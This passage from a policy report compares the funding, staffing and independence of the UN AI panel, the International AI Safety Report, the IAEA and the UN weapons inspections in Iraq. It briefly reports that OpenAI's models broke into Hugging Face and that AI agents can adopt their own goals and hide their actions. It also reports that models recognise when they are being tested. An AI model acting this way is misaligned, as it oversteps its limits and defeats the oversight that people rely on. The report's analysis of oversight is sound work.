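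Extra money comes from voluntary contributions. A June 2025 UN draft of the resolution would have let governments, companies and foundations give without disclosing it. In the next draft, negotiators added that contributions must be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and the Assembly kept those words. The panel's secretariat has since thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and in-kind help, and acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without them. The Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, also pledged money at the launch of the network of AI institutes.

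The secretariat did not say how much each donor gave, how much each promised for later years or how much was cash. Tech Policy Press's *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises the omission and argues that naming donors does not manage their influence. The criticism is fair, and the missing sums also matter for planning. The panel could manage without Germany's money if it made up 20 per cent of the total, but might have to stop meeting in person if it made up 80 per cent.

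### The UN's cash shortage

The panel was formed as the UN was running short of cash. When Secretary-General António Guterres presented the 40 candidates in February 2026, a journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the panel's first report, and asked how it would pay for the panel. Guterres replied that he had "no doubt" about finding funds for a cause of global interest, according to a UN transcript. He also said he expected member states to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules. When asked whether the United States would pay, he said only that "obligations are obligations".

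On 30 June, the day before the panel published its report, the Assembly agreed to reform the budget rules, giving Guterres part of what he wanted. In remarks carried by UN Web TV, he said the old budget process had contained a "fundamental contradiction". Members often pay late or not at all, yet the rules had required the UN to credit them with unspent money, some of which it had never received. The reform can make the UN less likely to run out of cash during the year, but it does not replace unpaid dues or restore the posts the Assembly has cut.

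The cuts affect some of the panel's staff more than others. Twelve of the 21 work in the UN Secretariat, at the digital office, the human rights office or the Department of Peace Operations. If the 21 per cent cut in regular-budget posts for 2026 applied to them proportionally, the panel would lose two or three of the 12. The other nine work for the UN University and agencies with their own budgets, so a Secretariat shortfall affects them only indirectly. Those budgets are vulnerable too. For example, the United States is due to leave UNESCO, which supplies three of the rapporteurs, at the end of December 2026.

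The shortage has not stopped the panel from delivering so far, but it may have limited the size of the support team. Two of the nine people from the digital office work on fundraising and logistics. The panel's biggest constraint in 2026 was probably time, because its members first met on 3 March and had to report by the beginning of July.

### Cost, speed and breadth

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva five days later. The report has about 45 pages of text and covers seven subjects, including cybersecurity, agriculture and child safety. It brings together existing research and makes no policy recommendations. The United Nations expects the first comprehensive report in 2027, and it should be ready for the governments' next meeting in New York that May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's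 web page *Preliminary Report*.

The panel can also work between annual reports. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The members concluded that the companies had neglected basic cybersecurity, but also that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. They published the brief seven weeks before the European Commission asked OpenAI for more detail about its safety incidents. Oweke points out that these faster briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and this one came out in an unedited version.

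The British-funded report is longer than the UN panel's and took more time. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that the second edition has 220 pages and contributions from about 100 experts. It appeared eight months after Mila's contract began. The team had already decided that one report a year was too slow and published updates in October and November 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) shows that the secretariat was nearly the same for the second update. Both bodies are much faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments take six to seven years, partly because governments review drafts and approve the summaries.

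Neither the report nor the panel is expensive. The two contracts for the report's second edition came to £782,820, less than the smallest of the AI Office's six contracts for evaluation. That figure excludes the salaries of the nine British officials and the time of the unpaid reviewers. The UN has not published a cost for its panel. If the 12 people from the digital office and the UN University gave half their time for four months and the nine rapporteurs gave a quarter, the work would total roughly 2.75 person-years. That would cost about €340,000 at the €125,000 a year used earlier for an evaluator, and probably more at New York salaries, plus travel and translation. A medium-sized country could pay for both models, so cost is a poor reason to prefer either.

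The UN panel's advantage is its breadth. Its members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, including Russia, Iran, Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis. China, Germany and the United States have two each. Of these three, only Germany is on the list of donors, so countries evidently do not have to pay for seats. The British report has a broad group of advisers, but nearly all of its 33 writers work at institutions in Europe or North America, and Concordia AI in Beijing is the clearest exception. The difference matters for credibility in countries that suspect Western governments of writing the rules for everyone, and some of those countries may prefer to produce their own. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* mentions a planned counterpart from the Global South.

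The two bodies share some experts. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, for instance, are members of the UN panel and senior advisers to the British-funded report. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they shared no experts, and Bengio's retirement or illness would hurt both.

### Can a single funder shape the conclusions?

Britain has its greatest influence on the report before anyone starts writing, and ministers don't need to ask for changes to the text to have it. A British minister appoints the chair, who decides the final scope and chooses the writers and senior advisers. Officials from a British institute then help run the process. Every contract has lasted less than a year, so a team that hopes for another has a reason not to embarrass its client.

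The strongest evidence for this worry is that the team narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the first edition's treatment of bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. A year earlier, the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias, so the report's new scope resembles its funder's priorities. Bengio says the team consulted widely and chose the narrower scope because rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high and because the UN panel would cover the broader subjects. That is also plausible, and the UN panel did go on to cover several of those subjects.

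The editorial rules are the main safeguard against British influence. The chair and the independent writers jointly had full discretion over the content. No government approves the text, so Britain has less formal power over it than any government has over an IPCC summary. Nominees of 29 countries, including China, read a draft and could complain publicly if the writers distorted the evidence, as could reviewers from civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The writers make no policy recommendations, which removes the most obvious place for a funder to interfere. They are also hired through Mila, so they answer to Bengio and not to a British official.

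The rules seem to have protected at least one finding that is awkward for Britain. The International AI Safety Report concluded that reliable safety testing before a model's release had become harder, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Such testing is a large part of the British institute's work, but a harder job could also justify a bigger budget, so the example is only suggestive. The rules probably protect the findings well, but they cannot protect the choice of subject or guarantee another edition. A second funder, or a chair appointed by all the nominating governments, would help with both.

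Having several donors does not guarantee the UN panel's independence either. The Assembly invited the private sector to contribute, so an AI company could legally fund the panel that assesses it, though none was on the July list. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. Those ties are weaker than those of the four members who receive salaries from big technology firms. The panel's main protection is disclosure, which would be more effective if the panel also published the sums involved and kept members out of discussions about their employers.

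The panel also has to write its own procedures because, Oweke explains, governments could not agree on detailed rules. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some say in how the panel runs, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The resulting arrangement gives the panel strong protection from governments on paper, and UN officials do not review or approve its findings. But the panel also writes its own rules on conflicts of interest and must enforce them against its own members.

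### What one government can stop

A British minister could end the present arrangement without an announcement by not signing the next contract, but no other country can block the report. The United States nominated nobody to advise on the 2026 edition, and the work continued.

The UN panel is harder to abolish but easier to weaken. American opposition did not prevent the appointments, and only the Assembly could close the panel. The Assembly may decide whether to continue it during a review planned for 2027, more than a year before the members' terms end. In the meantime, a large country can shrink the offices that supply the staff by withholding its dues, and a donor can withdraw at any time. The founding resolution contains no procedure for replacing a member who resigns, although the 2,600 applicants would provide plenty of candidates.

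The British report would be easier to save. The Crown owns the text, but an open licence lets anyone reuse it, and most of the writers work outside the British government. Canada, where Bengio and Mila are based, could take over the arrangement for less than £1 million a year plus the cost of a secretariat. But the contracts last ten months, so a new host would not have long to act before the team dispersed.

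## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspectors, lent experts and unpaid dues

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel rely on other people's published research, but a body that inspected AI developers would need its own inspectors. The usual model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957, is based in Vienna and employs about 2,500 people. Its safeguards department checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Inspectors measure and seal the material, review footage from the agency's cameras and compare the results with the records that each government must keep.

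The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied nuclear safeguards for 190 states in 2024. According to the agency, its staff carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Compulsory dues pay for most of this work. The agency employs its own inspectors, and its richer members lend experts and provide equipment and training sites.

### What safeguards cost

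The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Of this, €6.0 million is for large investments. Nuclear verification, the safeguards department's work, gets €171.4 million, or 39 per cent of the running costs. That is more than twice what the British government spends each year on its AI Security Institute.

Dues do not cover everything the agency plans to do. It has listed another €159.4 million of running costs across its programmes that will need voluntary contributions, or €37 for every €100 of running costs covered by dues.

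The gap is partly deliberate. The IAEA had proposed a 2026–2027 budget that kept up with prices, which it expected to rise by 3.8 per cent a year. Its members agreed only to the same cash amount as in 2025. The IAEA puts the reduction at €51.0 million over the two years, which works out at about €17 million in 2026 and €34 million in 2027. In 2027 the budget will buy about 7 per cent less than in 2025.

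Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, trace policies like this to the Geneva Group, an alliance of the main Western contributors that has tried to hold down the cost of UN organisations since the 1960s. As the inspectors' work grew, some of the governments that insisted on low budgets voluntarily gave extra money to the programmes they considered vital. This let them limit what everyone had to pay and still choose which work went ahead.

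Carlson and Tilemann also write that the agency has some 800 inspectors. That number probably covers the whole safeguards department, including analysts, technicians and laboratory staff. In recent years the IAEA has usually reported around 275 inspectors, which would mean about 11 field checks per inspector each year. Most checks take more than one inspector, so each inspector takes part in more than that.

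### Germany's bill for 2026

The IAEA bases its members' dues on the UN's income-based scale, regardless of how many inspections each member needs. It adjusts the scale because the two organisations have different members. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) explains the method. The largest payer, the United States, is charged 25 per cent instead of its 22 per cent UN rate. The 21 members with the lowest rate stay at 0.001 per cent. The other members' UN rates add up to 77.944 per cent, but only 74.979 per cent is left to collect, so the IAEA multiplies each of those rates by 74.979 ÷ 77.944, or 0.9619599, to get the member's base rate.

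The agency then splits the 2026 dues into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for all other programmes, counting a dollar as a euro. Every member pays its base rate for the other programmes. For safeguards, poorer countries used to get a large discount, which the IAEA has been phasing out since 2006. The last group with a discount pays 88 per cent of its base rate and should reach the full rate in the early 2030s. Thirty-two members, most of them rich, make up the difference.

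Germany, one of the 32, has a UN rate of 5.692 per cent, according to *Barème des quotes-parts pour la répartition des dépenses*, the French text of the UN scale for 2025 to 2027. The table assumes that the countries with a discount have base rates totalling 10 per cent, which would leave €2.1 million for the 32 to cover, and that Germany pays about a tenth of that amount.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
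|---|---|---|
| Germany's base rate | 5.692% × 0.9619599 | 5.475% |
| Share of the general budget | 5.475% × €266.6 million | €14.6 million |
| Share of the safeguards budget | 5.475% × €172.4 million | €9.4 million |
| Share of other members' discount | about 10% × €2.1 million | €0.2 million |
| Total | | €24.2 million |

By the same method, South Africa owes about €1 million and the United States at least €110 million. Members should pay by the start of the year or within 30 days of the agency's request, whichever is later.

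### Hiring and training inspectors

The IAEA's statute, its founding treaty, requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Under the statute, competence comes first in hiring, but managers should also consider geographical balance and what each member contributes, so countries that pay more can expect more posts.

Most professional staff start on a three-year contract and normally have to leave after seven years. This rule gives more nationalities a turn and brings in people with recent experience, but it also makes inspectors leave when they are most useful. The agency can make exceptions, and it probably makes many for inspectors. With 275 inspectors and a strict seven-year limit, it would need to replace about 39 a year. But only 11 people finished its introductory course for new inspectors in the year to June 2025, and another 11 had started in March, according to the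 IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Even at 22 a year, replacing all the inspectors would take more than 12 years.

The course lasts six months and has ten modules. Training also includes practice inspections, and the department ran three comprehensive ones that year. After that, staff take shorter courses throughout their careers. The department ran 47 courses that year, some of them several times, and held 34 of the 78 sessions outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear facilities in member states. New inspectors have to learn their way around a working enrichment plant or fuel store, and the agency has neither. It says these courses "rely heavily" on the facilities and people its members provide.

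Few developing countries have a nuclear industry where future inspectors could start their careers. Since 1983 the IAEA has run traineeships for young graduates and professionals, and 191 people from 75 states have completed one. The 2024 group spent nine months in the programme and had eight members, four from Africa and the others from the Middle East and South-East Asia. Trainees are meant to go home and work on nuclear energy or safeguards, so the programme strengthens the inspectorate less than the national authorities it deals with. The programme is also very small for an agency with 180 members, averaging fewer than five trainees a year.

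In 2024 the department added TechTrack, a route into its own junior technical jobs, and people of more than 100 nationalities applied. The agency wants up to 20 posts, but donors have to pay for them. A government that funds a post could lose interest after a few years, just as the person in it became experienced.

The IAEA has been cutting the cost of staff benefits, including health insurance for retired staff. The EU (2026) supported the agency's budget update in May but hoped the insurance savings would not make it harder to recruit and keep people.

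### Refusing an inspector

A state can refuse any individual inspector. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA sends each proposed inspector's name, nationality, qualifications and grade to the government, which has 30 days to reply. The government can object then or later, without having to prove bias or incompetence, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that supervise the agency. Countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, have three months to object to an inspector, who is considered accepted if they don't.

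A government's right to reject individual inspectors makes it easier to let foreigners into its most sensitive plants, but it also gives a hostile government a legal way to weaken inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the core team of experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Some were experts in uranium enrichment, the part of Iran's programme that worried other governments most. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. The IAEA could appoint replacements, but they would lack the removed inspectors' years of experience at the Iranian plants.

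In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to accept more inspectors, but generally only from countries it had diplomatic relations with, which ruled out Americans. The IAEA could work within that limit because it employs inspectors from dozens of countries.

### Equipment, training sites and experts on loan

Members also contribute through support programmes, which supply research, equipment, test material and access to nuclear sites. The United States set up the first one in 1977, and 23 states and the European Commission now run them. In the year to June 2025 the programmes were working on 281 tasks for the safeguards department, more than 60 of them on training.

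Tasks usually start in Vienna, where the department sets out its needs in a two-year plan and sends written requests to one or more support programmes. Each government decides whether to accept a task and pays for its part. Staff on both sides then follow progress in a shared database and meet regularly to review current and proposed tasks. They held 41 such meetings in the year to June 2025.

One result is a robot that floats on the ponds where power stations store spent fuel and detects the faint glow that radiation produces in the water. Sweden and Finland helped the IAEA test it at nuclear sites, and Australia's programme wrote software to help it work with less supervision. The IAEA itself then decided that the robot was good enough for official checks. Inspectors have used it at several facilities, where it saves them time and reduces their exposure to radiation.

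Support programmes also supply cost-free experts. Typically, the department asks for someone with a particular skill, such as developing software or analysing satellite images. A government offers candidates, the agency accepts or rejects them, and the expert works in Vienna under an IAEA manager for a few years. The UN secretariat largely had to give up such experts after 1997, but the IAEA has its own rules and kept using them.

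The agency reserves the most sensitive work for its own staff. Only officials approved by the Board can become inspectors. For each country, a group of staff in the safeguards department evaluates all the information, including inspectors' findings, satellite images and trade data, and plans the next inspections. Senior managers and a departmental committee review the inspection plan, and the head of the department approves it. Every year the Director General reports to the Board on whether countries have kept their commitments. Cost-free experts can improve the tools staff use in this work, but they do not decide its conclusions.

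The IAEA also sends samples to 26 outside laboratories in 13 countries and at the European Commission. It codes the samples to hide their origin from the laboratories and regularly compares the laboratories' results. This makes it hard for a government to use its national laboratory to protect an ally.

### Do lent experts give rich members influence?

Carlson and Tilemann argue that voluntary funding can make the agency's work less neutral and give donors disproportionate influence over its priorities. Carlson used to run Australia's safeguards office, which has its own support programme, so he writes as an insider. The same argument applies to lent experts. A government can choose which requests to accept, so the department's tools may develop fastest where rich members have an interest. Lent experts may also have the same divided loyalties as those at the European Commission.

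Experts from support programmes have also helped shape the agency's methods. To decide how often to inspect a country, the IAEA estimates how long it would need to produce enough material for a bomb. These estimates rest on a model of a secret plant that experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define. Brazil was the only developing country among the 13. If the model made secret plants look too easy to build, countries with little nuclear industry, whose own experts had not helped write it, could face more inspections than they deserved.

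The available evidence suggests that the model did little harm. By June 2025 the department had applied its revised method to 45 countries, and for almost all of them the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell. This is the agency's own account, however, and it does not show how the number changed for each country. The 13 countries also included Russia and the United States, which would have made it hard for either side to bias the model without the other noticing.

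The agency has protections against divided loyalties. Its statute bars staff from taking instructions from any government and from revealing industrial secrets. Since 1997, it has also had special rules for confidential safeguards information that let people see only what their task requires. It keeps the most sensitive data on computers that are not connected to the internet. These rules control how people handle information, but they have less effect on which projects the agency can afford, which is where donors have the most influence.

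### When large members pay late

In September 2023 Grossi told the Board that the IAEA would run out of money within a month and be unable to pay salaries. Members owed more than €200 million, and 44 per cent of them, including the largest contributors, were in arrears, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. The United States had let the agency use some of its money "in a creative way" to get through that month. Grossi said the only comparable crisis had been in 1995. Members then paid, and the IAEA reported sound finances throughout 2024.

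The recovery did not last, and in November 2025 the agency was again short of cash. The EU (2025) pointed out that all its own member states had paid in full. By May 2026 the agency's members owed €124.2 million, which the EU (2026) called unprecedented. World Nuclear News gave a higher figure for 2023, but that was during the year, when some dues are always unpaid. The €124.2 million appears in the discussion of the 2025 accounts, so it is probably what members still owed after the year ended. It equals about 28 per cent of a year's budget, or more than three months of spending.

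In June, Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid that year's dues, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EU (2026). The IAEA was still working in September, so either some money must have arrived or managers must have postponed spending. Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the budget and have increasingly paid late. They describe the delays as bullying, and note that Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time. Late payments force the agency to reschedule or cancel work, even if the money eventually arrives.

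The IAEA's funding trouble may continue. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described US limits on funding for two international agencies, although the State Department had said that both directly advance US national security. The IAEA is probably one of them, since it is by far the largest body that checks on weapons of mass destruction.

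The only penalty for non-payment is the loss of voting rights once a member is more than two years in arrears. Carlson and Tilemann think this has been enough to prevent long defaults. But under this rule the United States could fall almost €220 million behind, half of the agency's annual budget, and still vote on how the agency spends other members' money. In August 2026 Grossi, who was running for UN Secretary-General, said that dues are an obligation but that he did not find it "illogical" for Washington to withhold money from a UN it was unhappy with, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. He was talking about the UN, and he had reason to avoid offending a country that could veto his candidacy, but large members can apply the same reasoning to the IAEA.

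To cope with unpaid dues, the agency's secretariat has proposed raising its cash reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million, and the EU supports the idea. A reserve that size would cover one month of the regular budget, which would help if a large member paid a few weeks late, but it would cover less than a third of what members owed in May 2026.

### Paying to monitor the Iran deal

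The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave the IAEA a large new task at short notice. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the agency had to check that Iran kept to them. Some limits were due to last as long as 25 years. The agency estimated that the work would cost €9.2 million a year, including about €3.0 million for the wider access Iran had agreed to under the Additional Protocol and €6.2 million for the other commitments. This was only about 5 per cent of today's verification budget, but the regular budget had no room for it, so the IAEA asked members for voluntary contributions. It later moved about half of the cost into the regular budget.

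Donors paid, and the agency kept monitoring the Iran nuclear deal after the United States left it in May 2018. Many governments badly wanted the inspections to work, and none had to give very much, so this was an easier test of voluntary funding than an unpopular or forgotten task would have been.

Political and military events, rather than a lack of money, disrupted the monitoring. Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025), although the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists checking them as a priority. The agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Some work resumed, but the conflict halted field checks again in February 2026. By June 2026 the inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station. They had not been able to verify Iran's 440 kilograms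 of highly enriched uranium for almost a year, according to the IAEA (2026).

One advantage of voluntary funding was that donors could stop paying for the special monitoring when it collapsed, without leaving permanent posts unfunded. This flexibility would have been dangerous if Iran had kept to the deal, because the agency would have needed new pledges every year for checks that were supposed to last decades.

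### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI inspectorate would have more trouble finding and keeping skilled people than the agency does. The physics of uranium does not change, so much of what an inspector learns in a six-month course is still useful years later. The agency recruits people who have worked for national laboratories, regulators and nuclear operators, and dozens of countries have such people. AI evaluators are few, and they have to learn new methods every few months. A body that trained 11 people at a time would also have to retrain many of its earlier graduates.

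Pay would make this worse for an AI body. The IAEA uses the common UN salary scale, which compares reasonably well with pay at national regulators and laboratories, its main competitors for staff. An AI body would compete with the top AI companies, and governments that refused the IAEA an increase for inflation might not let the new body pay above the UN scale.

The right to refuse inspectors would also cause more trouble for an AI body. The IAEA can usually find a replacement among its 275 inspectors, but an AI body with 20 qualified evaluators, several of them American or Chinese, could soon run out of people both governments would accept.

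Access to companies may be the biggest difference between nuclear and AI oversight. The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, and each government has to ensure that the operators in its country cooperate, whether private or state-owned. Governments have signed no such agreement on AI. Developers would also be giving inspectors access to something much easier to steal than nuclear fuel, because someone with full access to a model could copy it in hours.

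The IAEA also relies on equipment that works when no inspector is present. Its roughly 55,600 items, including cameras, seals and radiation sensors, cost €259 million and are in use in 59 states and at its headquarters. Its digital surveillance and sealing systems work more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Cameras and seals can show that nobody has moved a container of uranium since the last visit, but nothing comparable can yet show that a developer has not copied a model and continued training it in another data centre. An AI body would therefore need more people per site or more frequent visits.

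The United States and China have nuclear weapons and accept only limited inspections, so most of the IAEA work they pay for takes place in other countries. Most of the companies an AI agency inspected would be based in those two countries. If the two governments paid almost half of its budget, they could slow inspections of their own companies by paying late.

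## Weapons inspectors in Iraq: from staff on loan to UN employees

The IAEA employs its own inspectors and keeps experts on loan away from its conclusions, but the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) relied on people on loan for almost everything. The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. In December 1999, after reports that American intelligence had used the inspections for its own purposes, the Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose staff had to be UN employees.

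### Why UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors

UNSCOM had to start at once, and most people involved expected it to finish within about a year. Its first team was in Iraq within two months, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by its successor, UNMOVIC. Only governments had suitable people available. Very few people have ever mass-produced chemical or biological agents or put them into weapons, and those who have come from a handful of countries. Chief inspectors got three days of training in Bahrain, and the others learned on the job.

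The commission also had no approved budget and could offer only short-term posts. The Council had made Iraq liable for the costs, but Iraq did not agree to sell oil under UN control until November 1996. Until then, donations and frozen Iraqi assets funded UNSCOM. In December 1993 it had 135 staff in New York, Bahrain and Baghdad. UNSCOM's *Sixth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993) put its remaining funds at about $1 million, enough to last until mid-January.

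UNSCOM's cash costs were $25–30 million a year, according to the United Nations, and governments provided staff, aircraft and equipment worth about twice as much. The total cost was therefore about $75–90 million a year.

The Security Council asked a panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to review UNSCOM's work. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. UNSCOM had also overseen the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and 600 tonnes of chemical agents, and had uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had hidden until 1995. The panel concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM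 and the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own work, though much of what they counted was physical wreckage, which is hard to exaggerate.

Borrowing staff worked less well over time. Governments sent some of their best experts at first but later tended to offer less experienced people. UNSCOM often could not get the same inspectors back for a follow-up visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about the site and the Iraqi officials who ran it.

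### What American intelligence did with the inspections

Reports that the United States had used UNSCOM for spying appeared in January 1999, a few weeks after the inspectors left Iraq ahead of American and British air strikes. Some of the claims are better supported than others.

In the best-established case, inspectors in 1996 and 1997 carried commercial scanners that recorded the coded radio communications of Saddam Hussein's security forces. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported this in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, citing American and UN officials. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this and had reason to want it, because the same forces were hiding weapons from the inspectors. But those forces also protected Saddam Hussein, so Washington learned about the security of a leader it wanted to remove.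 American officials confirmed the eavesdropping and described the extra information as a windfall.

A second operation, according to Gellman (1999), took place without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the relays that could pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. At least two other technicians whom Washington lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA. American officials knew that discovery of the operation could discredit international arms control, but they thought discovery was unlikely. They told neither Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, nor his Australian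 successor, Richard Butler. But Gellman's sources said the CIA told their American deputy, Charles Duelfer, so that headquarters would not interfere.

The story of the camera operation is probably true, at least in outline, but nobody has officially confirmed it. Gellman relied on anonymous officials and documents, and Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. But UNSCOM's technical staff had detected unexplained bursts of radio signals whenever American U-2 spy planes flew over. American spokesmen, who had earlier denied placing secret agents on the teams, would no longer repeat the denial.

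Scott Ritter, a former inspector who had quarrelled with Washington, went further, claiming that nine CIA officers were on an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. The evidence for this is the weakest, since Ritter did not prove all his claims, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

The inspectors' loyalty was a problem even without hidden antennas. Ekeus recalled that American team leaders had reported their findings straight to Washington in 1991, until he stopped it. An American official said in January 1999 that everyone the United States placed on the teams had worked for UNSCOM, but added that Washington questioned them afterwards. The European Commission's rules for seconded experts impose a lasting duty of discretion, which forbids this kind of debriefing. But such rules are designed for real experts with mixed loyalties,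 and they do little against a government that lends an intelligence officer instead.

An engineer on loan to a shared AI oversight body would have a similar opportunity when setting up the connection through which the body tests a company's unreleased model.

### Resolution 1284 and the new commission

Inspections had already stopped, and the reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Iraq had long claimed that UNSCOM was a cover for espionage. In March 1999 the Amorim panel recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible, limit the use of cost-free staff, and find an independent source of money. The Security Council adopted most of this in Resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999, by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). The resolution created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) to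 replace UNSCOM.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | mostly lent and paid by governments | UN employees on fixed-term contracts |
| Inspection teams | lent by governments for each mission | UN employees, some on short-term contracts |
| Income | donations and frozen Iraqi assets; a share of oil sales from December 1996 | a share of oil sales |
| Training | three days for chief inspectors | several weeks for everyone |
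| Equipment | mostly lent | mostly bought |
| Satellite images | almost all from governments | some bought, some from governments |

UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) allowed cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. In practice, governments lent people for supporting jobs, such as the medical and communications staff New Zealand provided. The commission did not have to tell the British government whom it hired, and in October 2002 a minister told Parliament that seven British nationals worked full-time for UNMOVIC "as far as we are aware" (Hansard, 2002). UN contracts cannot prevent spying, but they make it harder for a government to place an agent because the government doesn't choose the staff.

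UNMOVIC also changed how it handled intelligence. One office received everything governments sent, and its head shared sensitive material only with the chairman and people the chairman named. Staff could ask a government to clarify a tip, but were not to send intelligence back.

Politics still affected the choice of a leader under the new rules. The Secretary-General nominated Ekeus in January 2000, but Russia objected, and China and France wanted more consultations. The Council then agreed on Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA.

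### A fixed share of oil sales

UNMOVIC inherited its source of income from UNSCOM. Since December 1996 Iraq had been selling oil through a UN-controlled account, mainly to pay for food and medicine, and the inspectors received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds, or $8 million for every $1 billion sold. Sales of $3–4 billion a year were enough to cover UNSCOM's cash costs, but also replacing the free help from governments would have required sales of roughly $9–11 billion.

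This arrangement avoided the IAEA's trouble with late payers because the UN took the money before Iraq could spend it, and no large member could hold back its share. UNMOVIC still had to submit a budget every year, but it didn't have to ask governments for donations. The income also continued while Iraq kept the inspectors out, so UNMOVIC could spend more than two years recruiting and training people for inspections that might never happen, work that few governments would have donated money for.

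The income was unreliable because it depended on sanctions and on Iraq's willingness to export oil. Iraq refused the sales for five years before accepting them, and the income stopped after the Council lifted sanctions in 2003. A fixed levy on AI developers' revenue would be steadier, but the companies' home governments would have to collect it and could stop passing it on.

### Training a reserve of inspectors

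UNMOVIC could not afford to employ every specialist it might need, so it trained people who kept their ordinary jobs and put them on a roster. When it needed them in Iraq, it gave them short-term UN contracts. The first course began in July 2000 and lasted a month. Others followed in or near Paris, Vienna, Ottawa and Geneva. They covered weapons technology, sampling, safety, Iraqi sensitivities and how to handle confrontations.

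UNMOVIC had trained 380 people of 55 nationalities by the end of February 2003, according to its *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003). The last 59 took their course in January and February, so 321 had finished training when inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, less than three weeks after the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm.

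At the end of February UNMOVIC had 202 people from 60 countries in Iraq, including 84 inspectors. A paper from earlier that winter, published by Sanctions and Security (2020), counted more than 100 inspectors. The lower figure probably reflects the staff rotation under way at the time. The 380 people on the trained roster included 49 headquarters staff. The other 331 amounted to about four trained people for every inspector in the field. A roster needs this surplus because not everyone can leave a regular job at short notice, and the work calls for different specialists at different times.

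Between November and 18 March, when they withdrew, the inspectors made 731 visits to 411 sites, 88 of which the UN had never inspected before. They arrived without notice, and Iraq nearly always let them in promptly.

### Did independence cost expertise?

UNMOVIC gained credibility by employing people from many countries. Its review found that this made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. Staff from countries without weapons programmes also brought other skills and sometimes moderated their colleagues' judgements.

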